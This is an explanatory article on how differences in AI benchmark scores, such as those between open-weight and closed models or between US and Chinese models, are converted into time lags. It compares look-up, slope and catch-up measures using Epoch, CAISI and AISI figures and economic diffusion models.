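# Converting capability gaps between AI models into gaps measured in time

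## What it means to say that one AI model is months behind another

Researchers, companies and governments often describe the distance between two AI models as a length of time, saying for example that one model is eight months behind another or that one country leads by a year. Such figures come from converting a difference in test scores into months. On May 29, 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, published one such gap in both points and months. It compared open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on the developer's computers and are used through an interface. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on Epoch's capability index, and Epoch also put the gap at four months.

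### Two distances on one chart

The frontier is the highest capability score that any model has reached by a given date. On a chart with release dates along the bottom and scores up the side, it forms a staircase that stays flat until a model beats the best score so far, then steps up on the day that model came out. A second staircase, for open-weight models alone, is lower and further to the right. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a blog post that uses Epoch's scores, draws much the same pair of lines.

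The vertical distance between the two staircases on a given day is the capability gap, in points. The time lag is the horizontal distance from the follower's staircase left to the leader's higher one. It measures how long ago the leader first had the capability that the follower has now.

In Epoch's table, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, scores 151.6. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro followed three days later with 159.4, so the vertical distance was just under 8 points. The horizontal distance was about five months, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 on November 18, 2025. Epoch's own figure is a little shorter because it averages over many days and allows for error in the scores. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 is wide, running from 148 to 159.

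The leader is whichever developer, country or group of models is at the frontier, and the follower is the one compared with it. The size of the gap depends on which groups are compared. When Epoch AI grouped models by country instead of by license, it found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average. Chinese models and open-weight models overlap a good deal but are not the same group. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is American and open-weight, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus is Chinese and available only through an interface.

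### Why one test is not enough

All these scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. A single benchmark is a poor measure of the distance between two models, because the gap can vary widely from one benchmark to another. In a spring 2026 evaluation, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave the same tests to GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. On a set of high-school competition mathematics problems, GPT-5.5 got 99% right and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 96%, a gap of 3 percentage points. On a set of hacking challenges, they scored 71% and 32%, a gap of 39 points.

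The mathematics test had become too easy to separate the models. A test can also be too hard. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. A benchmark can distinguish between models only while they get a middling share of it right, and models now pass through that range in months or a few years. Comparing models over a longer period therefore requires some way to link easy tests to hard ones.

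Both Epoch and CAISI borrow theirs from exams. Item response theory is a statistical method for comparing students who have sat different papers. It gives each student one number for ability and each question one number for difficulty, and it assumes that the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, and to 95% at three units above. The curve flattens toward 100% or 0% when ability is far above or far below difficulty, so tests that are much too easy or too hard barely distinguish between models. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the whole table of results. Because it estimates both together, two models need not have taken the same tests, as long as a chain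 of other models and tests connects them.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, however hard the question is.

### The two scales

CAISI uses the formula almost as it stands, with AI models as the students and individual benchmark tasks as the questions. It then relabels the units in the manner of Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. On this scale, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. (Its DeepSeek evaluation put the same thing as 200 points for three times the odds, which is the square root of ten with some rounding.)

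In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 on this scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each give or take 28 points. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14. So if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a certain task half the time, the scale implies that GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time. CAISI also reported the gap as a lag of about eight months, because it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out roughly eight months earlier.

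The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, works with whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, and it adds a third number. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each benchmark has a slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract puzzles with a steep slope, an increase in ECI from 140 to 150 raises a model's expected score from 25% to 72%. On WeirdML, a collection of unusual machine-learning problems with a shallow slope, the same increase raises it from 39% to 59%.

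This makes an ECI point harder to convert into odds than a CAISI point. With Epoch's slopes, the 8-point gap between open and closed models multiplies the odds of success by a bit more than five on ARC-AGI and by a bit less than two on WeirdML. On the CAISI scale the factor is the same for every task, because CAISI assumes a single slope. That assumption makes the scale simpler, and CAISI says it also predicts well, but real tests still differ from one another.

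The zero and unit of the ECI are arbitrary. The formula predicts the same scores if 10 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if they are all doubled and the slopes halved. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that scores are meaningful only when models are compared. It also treats a one-point difference as equally impressive anywhere on the scale, which is open to dispute.

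Epoch calculates the ECI from benchmark results alone, without using release dates or amounts of computing power. This is important for any conversion into months, because if the frontier rises steadily when plotted against time, that is a finding about AI progress rather than an artifact of the method.

### What the scores leave out

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number per model is a simplification. In their data, Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Because models have different strengths, the lag between them also depends on the skill measured. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, to be about level overall with a US model from the previous December, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity it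 was level with a US model from February, a lag of four months.

The choice of tests can matter even more than the choice of skill. On the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as US models that were two months old. CAISI, which fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that were not public, found a gap of eight months. Epoch, which relies heavily on public benchmarks, says its four-month figure may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. It adds that closed labs sometimes hold back their best models, which the comparison therefore leaves out.

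*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) cautions that AI benchmark data often looks quite unlike the human test data for which the standard statistical methods were designed. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation used 35 models, a small group by the standards of school exams. The scores can still be useful, but a lag of "four months" carries their uncertainty, plus whatever the conversion to time adds.

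### Who uses figures in months, and for what

In Washington these figures come up mostly in arguments over export controls, the rules that limit which advanced chips American companies may sell to China. In written testimony to the House select committee on China in April 2026, Kyle Chan put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind and named the controls as one of the constraints on Chinese labs. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued that tighter controls, together with action against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would share in that lead, so it has a commercial interest in the policy as well as a view about safety. By November news coverage had turned to forecasts, such as the lag of up to nine months in Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

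Gaps between chips are also measured in months, which can cause confusion. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* describes a reported US plan to sell chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art". Models trained on those chips would not necessarily be 18 months behind too.

Safety planners treat the same kind of number as a deadline. Once an open-weight model is released, its developer cannot withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore treats the gap in hacking ability between the best closed models and open-weight models as the time defenders with access to the closed models have to fix weaknesses before similar abilities reach everyone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months in summer 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

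AISI measured a time lag, which is how long ago closed models had the abilities that open ones have today. The deadline for defenders, though, is the catch-up time, which is how long open models will take to reach what closed models can do today. The two are equal only if open models keep matching closed models' advances after the same delay as before. Two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had just made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever recorded, and AISI said its result could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them.

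The largest question people bring to these figures is which actors will hold advanced AI, and how many. One possible outcome is multipolarity, in which several actors hold advanced AI of comparable power and none can dominate the rest. At the other extreme, one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all the others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first explicitly defined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014). The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that such an advantage depends on the situation. A technology that could have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

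Anthropic's essay describes one future for 2028 in which the United States and its allies have a commanding lead, and another in which China is close behind or ahead. The company argues that a government could field a new military capability within weeks of getting it. If so, a lead of even a few months leaves time to use it. But how much the leader can do in that time depends on how much more capable its models are, which can't be worked out from the length of the lead alone. A year's lead might amount to very little if models barely improved during that year, while a lead of a few months could be overwhelming if the best models improved enough in that time.

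The frontier's speed has varied. Epoch AI found that the frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that ability gained 6 points a year. A four-month lead therefore amounts to 2 points when the frontier advances at 6 points a year, and nearly 5 when it advances at 14.

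## Three ways to turn a score difference into months

Converting a score difference into months means dividing it, explicitly or implicitly, by a rate of improvement. The methods in use differ mainly in whether they take the leader's rate over the last few months, a typical rate for the frontier, or the follower's rate over the coming months.

Write F(t) for the frontier score on date t, and f(t) for the follower's best score on the same date. The capability gap is

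gap = F(t) − f(t)

and people read three different lengths of time into it.

### What each measure asks

The time lag answers the question "how long ago was the leader where the follower is now?" As a formula:

time lag = t − T, where T is the earliest date with F(T) ≥ f(t)

Look-up conversion finds T in the record of past releases and needs no assumption about the speed of progress. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a web page that applies the same formula to 23 open-weight models, includes a warning that applies to every look-up. The result measures how much earlier a leading model reached the follower's score, not how far the follower is from the top. In June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already at 60, but the 3.4-month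 figure does not reflect that nine-point gap.

A look-up can also work without a common scale. AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks, and got about as far as the older Opus 4.5 in a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. Subtracting each Claude model's release date from GLM-5.2's gives the two ends of AISI's range, four months and seven months.

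Slope conversion answers "how long does the frontier usually take to gain this many points?"

time gap = (F(t) − f(t)) / r

Here r is the rate of progress. This method does need a scale on which a point is worth the same everywhere, and a single number for the frontier's rate of progress.

The catch-up time answers "how long until the follower gets to where the leader is now?"

catch-up time = the smallest C with f(t + C) ≥ F(t)

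The target stays fixed at the leader's score on date t. A follower can keep catching up in this sense without ever drawing level, because the leader has usually improved by then. C depends on the follower's future progress, so on date t it can only be a forecast. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), published just after the Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model, calls the first measure the backward-looking gap and the last one the forward-looking gap. It notes that "the gap" typically refers to the backward-looking one.

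### Epoch's look-up, day by day

Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models are four months behind the frontier is an average of 148 daily measurements. For each day from January 1 through May 28, 2026, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score among those available by then. It then found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that open-weight model, and counted the days since.

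ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch used resampling to decide when one model was "not significantly better" than another. It randomly resampled its whole collection of benchmark results, with some results appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculated every model's score each time. It then compared the two models within each resample, which matters because an unusual draw can raise or lower both scores together. If the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch counted it as having plausibly caught up.

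On May 1, for example, the best open model was Kimi K2.6. The frontier had first passed its score on November 18, with Gemini 3 Pro, so the central estimates alone give a lag of 164 days, or 5.4 months. If Kimi K2.6 beat Gemini 3 Pro in one resample out of twenty, the date would move to December 11, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, and the lag would drop to 4.6 months. If Kimi K2.6 also beat GPT-5.2 Pro that often, the date would move to February 5 and the lag would be under three months.

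This benefit of the doubt can only shorten a lag, and it does so most when scores are least certain, because an uncertain score is harder to tell apart from a better one. When Epoch required the open model's own estimate to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

Measuring the vertical gap doesn't require such a test. Epoch averaged the daily differences and got 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. At the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year, 8 points is 6.9 months, with an interval of 6.0 to 9.4 months.

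So slope conversion gives a result close to the strict look-up and well away from the published four months. A rough check supports this. If the frontier had covered 8 points in four months, its speed would have been 24 points a year. Covering them in six months would make it 16, which is much closer to the measured speed. Most of the difference between "four months" and "seven months" therefore comes from the 5% rule, and hardly any from the models.

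In October 2025, Epoch AI averaged the horizontal distance over score levels instead of days and got 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. An average over levels leaves out any part of the frontier that no open model has reached yet, and it stops counting the gap at each level once an open model reaches it. A daily average keeps counting for as long as the follower releases nothing. For its comparison of the United States and China, Epoch AI averaged over days again but treated models within one point of each other as equal. Its estimates of seven months for China and four months for open-weight models therefore use different definitions of "equal" and cover different periods.

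### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-R1

Averages hide how the conversions behave, so it helps to try them on single models. Epoch AI published a table of scores as they stood on September 1, 2026. (The frontier has moved since. By late October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were at 166 and two other models were ahead of them.)

The table lists Kimi K3 with a date of July 16, 2026 and a score of 157.33. The frontier model that day was Claude Fable 5, at 162.48, so the capability gap was 5.15 points.

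- By look-up, the first model at or above 157.33 was GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released on March 5. That was 133 days earlier, or 4.4 months.
- By slope, 5.15 points at 14 points a year is 0.37 years, which is also 4.4 months.

A hybrid of the two methods uses the straight line that Epoch fits through the models that set new records, and finds the date when that line, instead of the real frontier, crossed 157.33. That was around February 10, which puts Kimi K3 about 5.1 months behind. The extra weeks arise because nobody had set a new record for five weeks by mid-July, while the line had risen to 163.4, 0.9 points above the best released model. At the line's slope, 0.9 points corresponds to about three weeks.

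All of this is consistent with the judgment-based estimate in *On Kimi K3*, a review of the model, that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

The slope and look-up methods give different results for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model that DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025. It scores 139.72, which is 2.95 points below the 142.67 of OpenAI's o1, then the frontier model. The slope method converts that gap to 2.5 months. The look-up method gives 1.1 months, because o1 was the first model to score above 139.72 and had been out for only 34 days.

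### A frontier that rises in steps

The two models fall on different parts of the staircase. From September 12 to December 17, 2024, the frontier stood at 136.64, the score of OpenAI's o1-mini. Then o1 raised it by six points, to 142.67. Any open model released on January 20 with a score above 136.64 and no higher than 142.67 would have had a lag of exactly 34 days. DeepSeek-R1, released that day, scored about halfway between the two. Epoch's 90% interval for its score, 137.3 to 140.8, lies within that range, so any score in the interval gives the same lag.

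A score slightly below 136.64 would instead have made the lag 130 days. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that lag for DeepSeek-R1 using the same kind of look-up on a different scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Counting back 130 days from January 20, 2025 gives September 12, 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview. Placing DeepSeek-R1 on different sides of a step was enough for the two indexes to give lags of one month and four months.

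Kimi K3's agreement at 4.4 months is also partly luck. Its score interval, 154.7 to 159.7, spans several steps. With the other models' scores held fixed, the look-up gives 7.1 months at the bottom of that interval and 2.8 at the top.

In Epoch's table, 13 reasoning models set new records between September 2024 and June 2026, one every 53 days on average. The longest wait was 104 days, after o1. Each record raised the top score by between 0.3 and 6.0 points. A lag looked up from these records can't be much more precise than the gaps between them, so quoting it to the day overstates its precision.

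*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to turn a score difference into months. The first measures the lag from the frontier model scoring just above the follower, which tends to make the lag too short. The second uses the frontier model just below, which tends to make it too long. The third fits smooth lines to the scores of each side's frontier models and measures the time between the lines. For Kimi K3, the three methods give 4.37, 5.29 and 6.08 months, respectively. The analysis used a preliminary score almost two points lower than Epoch's later one, but both scores fall between the same two American models, so the first two estimates do not change. The author prefers the fitted lines because they treat both sides alike and show whether the gap is growing, but concedes that they can hide a sudden break in the trend.

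A simple compromise is to assume that the frontier rose steadily between one record and the next, and to read off the date at the follower's score. With Epoch's September scores, the readings come out like this:

| | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to the frontier, in points | 5.15 | 2.95 |
| Months by look-up (next model above) | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Months to the next model below | 5.3 | 4.3 |
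| Months if the frontier rose steadily in between | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| Months by slope, at 14 points a year | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Months by Epoch's fitted line | 5.1 | 2.2 |

For DeepSeek-R1, the three readings that smooth the frontier in some way agree to within half a month, but the plain look-up gives a different result. The look-up is accurate, since a closed model at least as good as DeepSeek-R1 had been on sale for only 34 days, but it is a poor guide to how far behind DeepSeek was in any broader sense.

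### What a new release does to each number

The steps also make the lag in days and the gap in points change at different times. When neither side releases anything, the gap stays the same while the lag grows by a day every day. Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind on December 3. The model it had matched was still Claude Fable 5.1, so the 29-day increase was just the time that had passed.

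When the leader releases a better model, the reverse happens. On April 20, 2026, Kimi K2.6 was 7.6 points below the frontier by Epoch AI's September scores. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 10.7 points. At 14 points a year, the slope conversion rose from 6.5 months to 9.2. The look-up lag was about five months and grew by only those three days. It is counted from the date the frontier first passed Kimi K2.6, which was the previous November, and a better leading model doesn't change that date, however large the improvement.

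An advantage of this insensitivity is that the look-up often gives the same result after the scores are revised. Epoch refits the whole index as results come in, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* warns that values may shift slightly even for models whose own data have not changed. The shift can be larger. Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro were 7.8 points apart in the May table and 10.7 apart in the September table. That change alone adds two and a half months to the slope conversion, but the look-up leads back to Gemini 3 Pro in both tables.

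### Catch-up time

For older models, the catch-up time can be measured rather than forecast, because the follower has since caught up. In Epoch's table, the first open-weight model to pass o1's score of 142.67 is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 dated July 25, 2025, with 144.77. That was 186 days after DeepSeek-R1's release on January 20, 2025. On the day of R1's release, open-weight models were 1.1 months behind by look-up and 2.5 months behind by slope, and they took 6.1 months to reach o1's score.

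Even this figure depends on the rule for what counts as catching up. DeepSeek's update of R1 on May 28, 2025 came within 0.7 points of o1. Under a lenient test like the one Epoch used in May 2026, that might well have counted, and the catch-up time would then have been 4.2 months, still nearly four times the look-up lag.

Measuring the gap for current models requires projecting the follower's progress. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* extended its Chinese trend line to 161, its estimated score for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and got March 7, 2027, with a 90% band from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. It reports this as a forward-looking gap of 11 months, counting from the launch of Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The definition of catch-up time used here counts from Kimi K3's announcement, so the same forecast gives a little under eight months.

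The wait was shorter on another index, where Raschka's dates imply that Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored every closed model public before September 1, 2026, including Claude Fable 5. On that index, an open-weight model had therefore passed the July frontier at most 111 days after Kimi K3's announcement. This suggests treating such forecasts with some caution, but it doesn't refute the forecast, because the two indexes weigh different tests.

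Why should catching up take longer than the lag, or less time? Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works through an economic model of two rival countries that keeps capability gap, calendar lag and catch-up time apart. The follower in it improves in two ways. It does its own research, and it also picks up knowledge that spreads from the leader, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, a little over a tenth in the main example:

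follower's monthly progress = own research + 0.106 × gap

The follower begins six months behind and needs 12 months to reach a leader that has stopped advancing. Both numbers are inputs taken from a scenario, and Gan chose the other parameters to fit them. In the model, both can be true because the follower slows down as it catches up. At the start, 81% of its progress comes from the leader's knowledge, but as the gap closes, there is less left to copy.

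Two followers with the same lag can have different catch-up times, because catch-up time depends on the follower's resources. The lag is measured from the leader's past progress and doesn't take those resources into account. In Gan's calculation, a follower six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much computing power as the leader.

The three measures diverge when development pauses. If both countries stop improving their models for two years while their computing power keeps growing, the capability gap stays the same. Gan finds that the catch-up time for a follower that then secretly resumes falls from 12 months to 5.7, because it has much more computing power. The look-up lag grows from six months to 30, because the leader passed the follower's level six months before the two-year pause began. A slope conversion that uses the frontier's current rate of progress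 is undefined, because that rate is zero.

### Models that exist before their release

All the dates above are release dates, or in a few cases announcement dates, and a laboratory has a model before it has a release. If the leader holds its models back for some time and so does the follower, the lag between the laboratories themselves is

lag inside the laboratories = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

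If two companies delay releasing their models by the same amount, the delays cancel out, but outsiders rarely know how long either delay was. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* suggests that more thorough safety testing by American companies could add another month to the American lead, which is a guess at the difference between the two delays.

Some release delays are on record. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, which was 42 days before its launch, though according to the analysis it may not have been the same version. Epoch AI's May table lists OpenAI's o3 as published on December 20, 2024, and released on April 16, 2025, almost four months later.

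Those four months make a large difference to the slope conversion for DeepSeek-R1. If o3 was already as good in December as the version OpenAI eventually released, the leader was at 147.06 when R1 came out. That raises the gap from 2.95 points to 7.3, and the converted lag from 2.5 months to 6.3. The look-up still gives 34 days, because o1 had passed R1's level three days before OpenAI announced o3. An unreleased model affects a look-up only if it is older than the first public model above the follower. Dating Mythos Preview from February 24 would affect Kimi K3 in this way, but would only raise its lag from 4.4 months to 4.7.

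A lag can therefore look normal even when unreleased models make the actual gap much larger than outsiders can see. In July 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* conjectured that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had already finished training. If that was right about Fable 5.1, which later scored 166, the leading model was nearly 9 points ahead of Kimi K3 that month, not about 5 as the public record shows.

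The follower's date can also be uncertain. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 but, as AISI noted at the time, planned to publish the weights only at the end of the month. Epoch's table uses the announcement date, while Raschka counts from the day the weights become public. For a defender worried about what anyone can download, the relevant date is when the weights are published, which makes the gap about two weeks longer.

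### When all three agree

All three methods give the same answer if the frontier rises at a constant rate of r points per month and the follower traces the same path L months later, so that f(t) = F(t − L). The gap is then r × L points, which slope conversion divides by r to get L. The look-up also gives L, because the frontier was at the follower's present level L months ago. The catch-up time is L too, because the follower will reach the leader's present level in another L months.

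How the three methods disagree depends on which condition fails. If the follower improves at a different constant rate q, the look-up and the slope conversion still match, but the catch-up time becomes the gap divided by q. For example, a follower 5.15 points behind a frontier that gains 14 points a year has a lag of 4.4 months, but if the follower gains only 7 points a year, it needs 8.8 months to reach the leader's present score. If the frontier rises in steps, the look-up can be off by up to the length of a step in either direction, as it was for DeepSeek-R1.

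The remaining condition is that the frontier's rate is constant. On a smooth frontier, the look-up lag equals the gap divided by the leader's average speed over that stretch. Slope conversion uses an assumed speed instead. The look-up therefore gives fewer months than slope conversion if the leader was faster than the assumed speed over that stretch, and more months if it was slower.

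## What acceleration and slowdown do to a fixed lead

Suppose a follower does everything the leader does, exactly six months later. While the leader improves at a steady pace, the capability gap between them stays the same. The gap widens if the leader speeds up and narrows if the leader slows down, even though the follower is still six months behind.

### The gap is what the leader gained during the delay

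Write F(t) for the frontier score, as before, and d for the delay. The follower's score today is the score the leader had d months ago, F(t − d), so

gap = F(t) − F(t − d)

The right-hand side is the number of points the leader gained in the last d months. That equals the length of the period times the leader's average speed during it:

gap = d × average rate of progress over the last d months

If the rate has hardly changed over that period, the current rate will do instead of the average:

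gap ≈ d × current rate of progress

Multiplying the delay by the leader's current pace gives the wrong gap when that pace is changing. Suppose the leader's pace rises evenly from 6 points a year to 14 over a six-month delay. The average pace is 10 points a year, so the gap is 5 points, but using the current pace would give 7. This shortcut overstates the gap when the leader is speeding up and understates it when the leader is slowing down. If the pace changes evenly, the error is half the delay times the change in pace, which here is a quarter of a year times 8 points a year, or 2 points.

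All of this assumes that the follower keeps its delay, which real followers may or may not do.

### A steady pace and a sudden jump

When the frontier advances at a steady rate, a six-month delay always produces the same gap in points. At the rate Epoch AI found for models without reasoning, 6 points a year, the gap is 3 points. At the reasoning models' rate of 14 points a year, it is 7 points.

If the frontier's rate of improvement jumps one day from 6 points a year to 14, the follower's rate makes the same jump six months later.

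| Months after the leader speeds up | Leader's gain since then | Follower's gain since then | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 12 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

The gap grows by two thirds of a point a month for six months and then stays at 7 points. The time lag is six months throughout that year.

During the climb, the leader moves more than twice as fast as the follower. Anyone who compared their recent progress would conclude that the follower would keep losing ground, although it is about to speed up by just as much. Slope conversion misleads in the opposite direction if it uses the leader's new rate. On the day of the switch, a gap of 3 points at 14 points a year converts to 2.6 months, down from six, although neither score has changed. The converted gap then takes half a year to return to six months.

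A slowdown from 14 points a year to 6 has the opposite effect. The gap falls from 7 points to 3 over six months, because the follower, six months behind, is still improving at the old rate. This can look like catching up. Three months in, the gap is 5 points and closing at 8 points a year, so extending the recent scores in a straight line predicts that the two will be level seven and a half months later. But the gap stops closing after another three months, at 3 points.

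A one-off jump in the frontier's level adds its full height to the gap, but only until the follower makes the same jump. Epoch's straight line for reasoning models starts at 137.3 on September 12, 2024, when its line for other models is at about 132.6. A follower repeating those two lines six months later would have been 3 points behind the day before and 7.7 points behind on the day itself. The gap would have widened to 11.7 points over the next six months, then dropped to 7 when the follower made the jump. It would have stayed at 7 instead of returning to 3 because the frontier was now improving faster.

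### When progress compounds

Some measures of AI capability grow by a steady percentage instead of a steady number of points. METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do on their own, keeps a running record of one such measure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times human experts on a set of software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in expert hours, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line did.

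If the horizon doubles every six months, a follower with a six-month delay is always one doubling behind. When the leader can manage two-hour tasks, the follower can manage one-hour tasks. A year later the figures are eight hours and four. The difference has grown from one hour to four, but the ratio is still two, so whether this lead has grown depends on whether one subtracts or divides. In general,

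leader's level ÷ follower's level = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Acceleration in the stronger sense, where the doubling time gets shorter, also raises the ratio. If the horizon started to double every three months instead of every six, the six-month delay would soon span two doublings, and the leader's horizon would be four times the follower's instead of twice.

Economists have had a version of this formula since the 1960s. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, wanted to know what education is worth when technology keeps changing. They compared the best technology available in a given year with the technology that businesses actually use, and assumed that the technology in use equals the best that was available w years earlier. If the best available technology grows at a constant rate λ (lambda), then

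best available ÷ in use = e^(λw)

With a lag of ten years and growth of 2% a year, the best available technology is 22% ahead of the technology in use. With growth of 5% a year, it is 65% ahead. If the best available technology stops improving, the technology in use eventually catches up.

Nelson and Phelps assumed that better-educated managers adopt new techniques sooner, so education shortens the lag w. Cutting the lag by one year raises the technology in use by about 2% in the slower economy and 5% in the faster one, but has no effect in a stagnant one. They concluded that the return to education is higher where technology advances faster. The same reasoning applies to any follower. Cutting the delay by one month raises the follower's score by half a point when the frontier gains 6 points a year, and by nearly 1.2 points when it gains 14.

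They were not satisfied with the fixed lag themselves. They thought it unreasonable that the lag should stay the same however profitable the waiting techniques were. They therefore worked out an alternative in which the technology in use makes up a certain share of its shortfall each year, much as knowledge spreads from leader to follower in Gan's model of two rival countries. In the long run, the shortfall then settles at a level that depends on the growth rate:

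shortfall as a fraction of technology in use = λ ÷ share made up each year

Nothing in this version holds the delay fixed, but it is possible to work out what the delay comes to. If businesses make up a tenth of the shortfall each year, the results are:

| Growth of the best technology, per year | Lead of the best technology over technology in use | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 9.1 years |
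| 4% | 40% | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 500% | 3.6 years |

When growth doubles from 2% to 4% a year, the lead also doubles and the lag hardly changes, so a fixed lag is a good approximation. The approximation is no longer good at 50% a year, because the lag is less than half as long as at 2%, even though the lead is 25 times as large.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimated how long 25 major technologies, from mechanical spindles to the internet, took to reach each of 139 countries. In 1820, by their estimate, the average delay was 42.5 years longer outside the West than in Western countries. They then simulated the Industrial Revolution with that difference held fixed, raising the growth that new technology made possible from 0.2% to 2% a year, starting in 1765. In the simulation, the ratio of Western to non-Western incomes had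 become 2.1 times as large by 2000.

The formula from 1966 gives almost the same answer. A 42.5-year delay makes a 9% difference in income when growth is 0.2% a year and a 134% difference when growth is 2%, so the faster growth multiplies the income ratio by 2.15. It is striking that a delay multiplied by a growth rate accounts for so much of the result of a far more detailed simulation.

In reality, the extra delay shrank from 42.5 years, because later technologies spread to poorer countries much sooner. When Comin and Mestieri let the delays shrink as they had historically, but left out changes in how heavily each country used the technologies it adopted, incomes in 2000 were about as far apart as in 1820. The shorter delays had roughly cancelled out the effect of faster growth. Actual incomes diverged a great deal, which they attribute largely to poorer countries using the newer technologies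 much less.

### When progress levels off or runs away

Suppose instead that the leader's score is approaching a ceiling 20 points above its present level and covers half of the remaining distance each year. The leader's pace starts at about 14 points a year and halves annually. A follower six months behind on the same path starts 8.3 points below the leader. The gap shrinks to 4.1 points after one year, 2.1 after two and about a quarter of a point after five. It continues to shrink toward zero, but the follower remains six months behind throughout.

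The gap would become too small to measure long before it disappeared. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is more than six points wide, so noise could easily hide a two-point gap. A look-up that treats statistically similar models as equal, as Epoch's did in May 2026, would then give a lag close to zero. People would reasonably say that the follower had caught up, and for most purposes it would have. But if somebody found a way past the ceiling and the follower again needed six months to copy it, the old gap could quickly reopen.

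It is hard to tell in advance whether a frontier is on an S-shaped curve, which starts out like an exponential and later flattens toward a ceiling. METR did not fit such a curve to its data because it had seen no sign of growth slowing. It adds that when only the rising part of the curve is available, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

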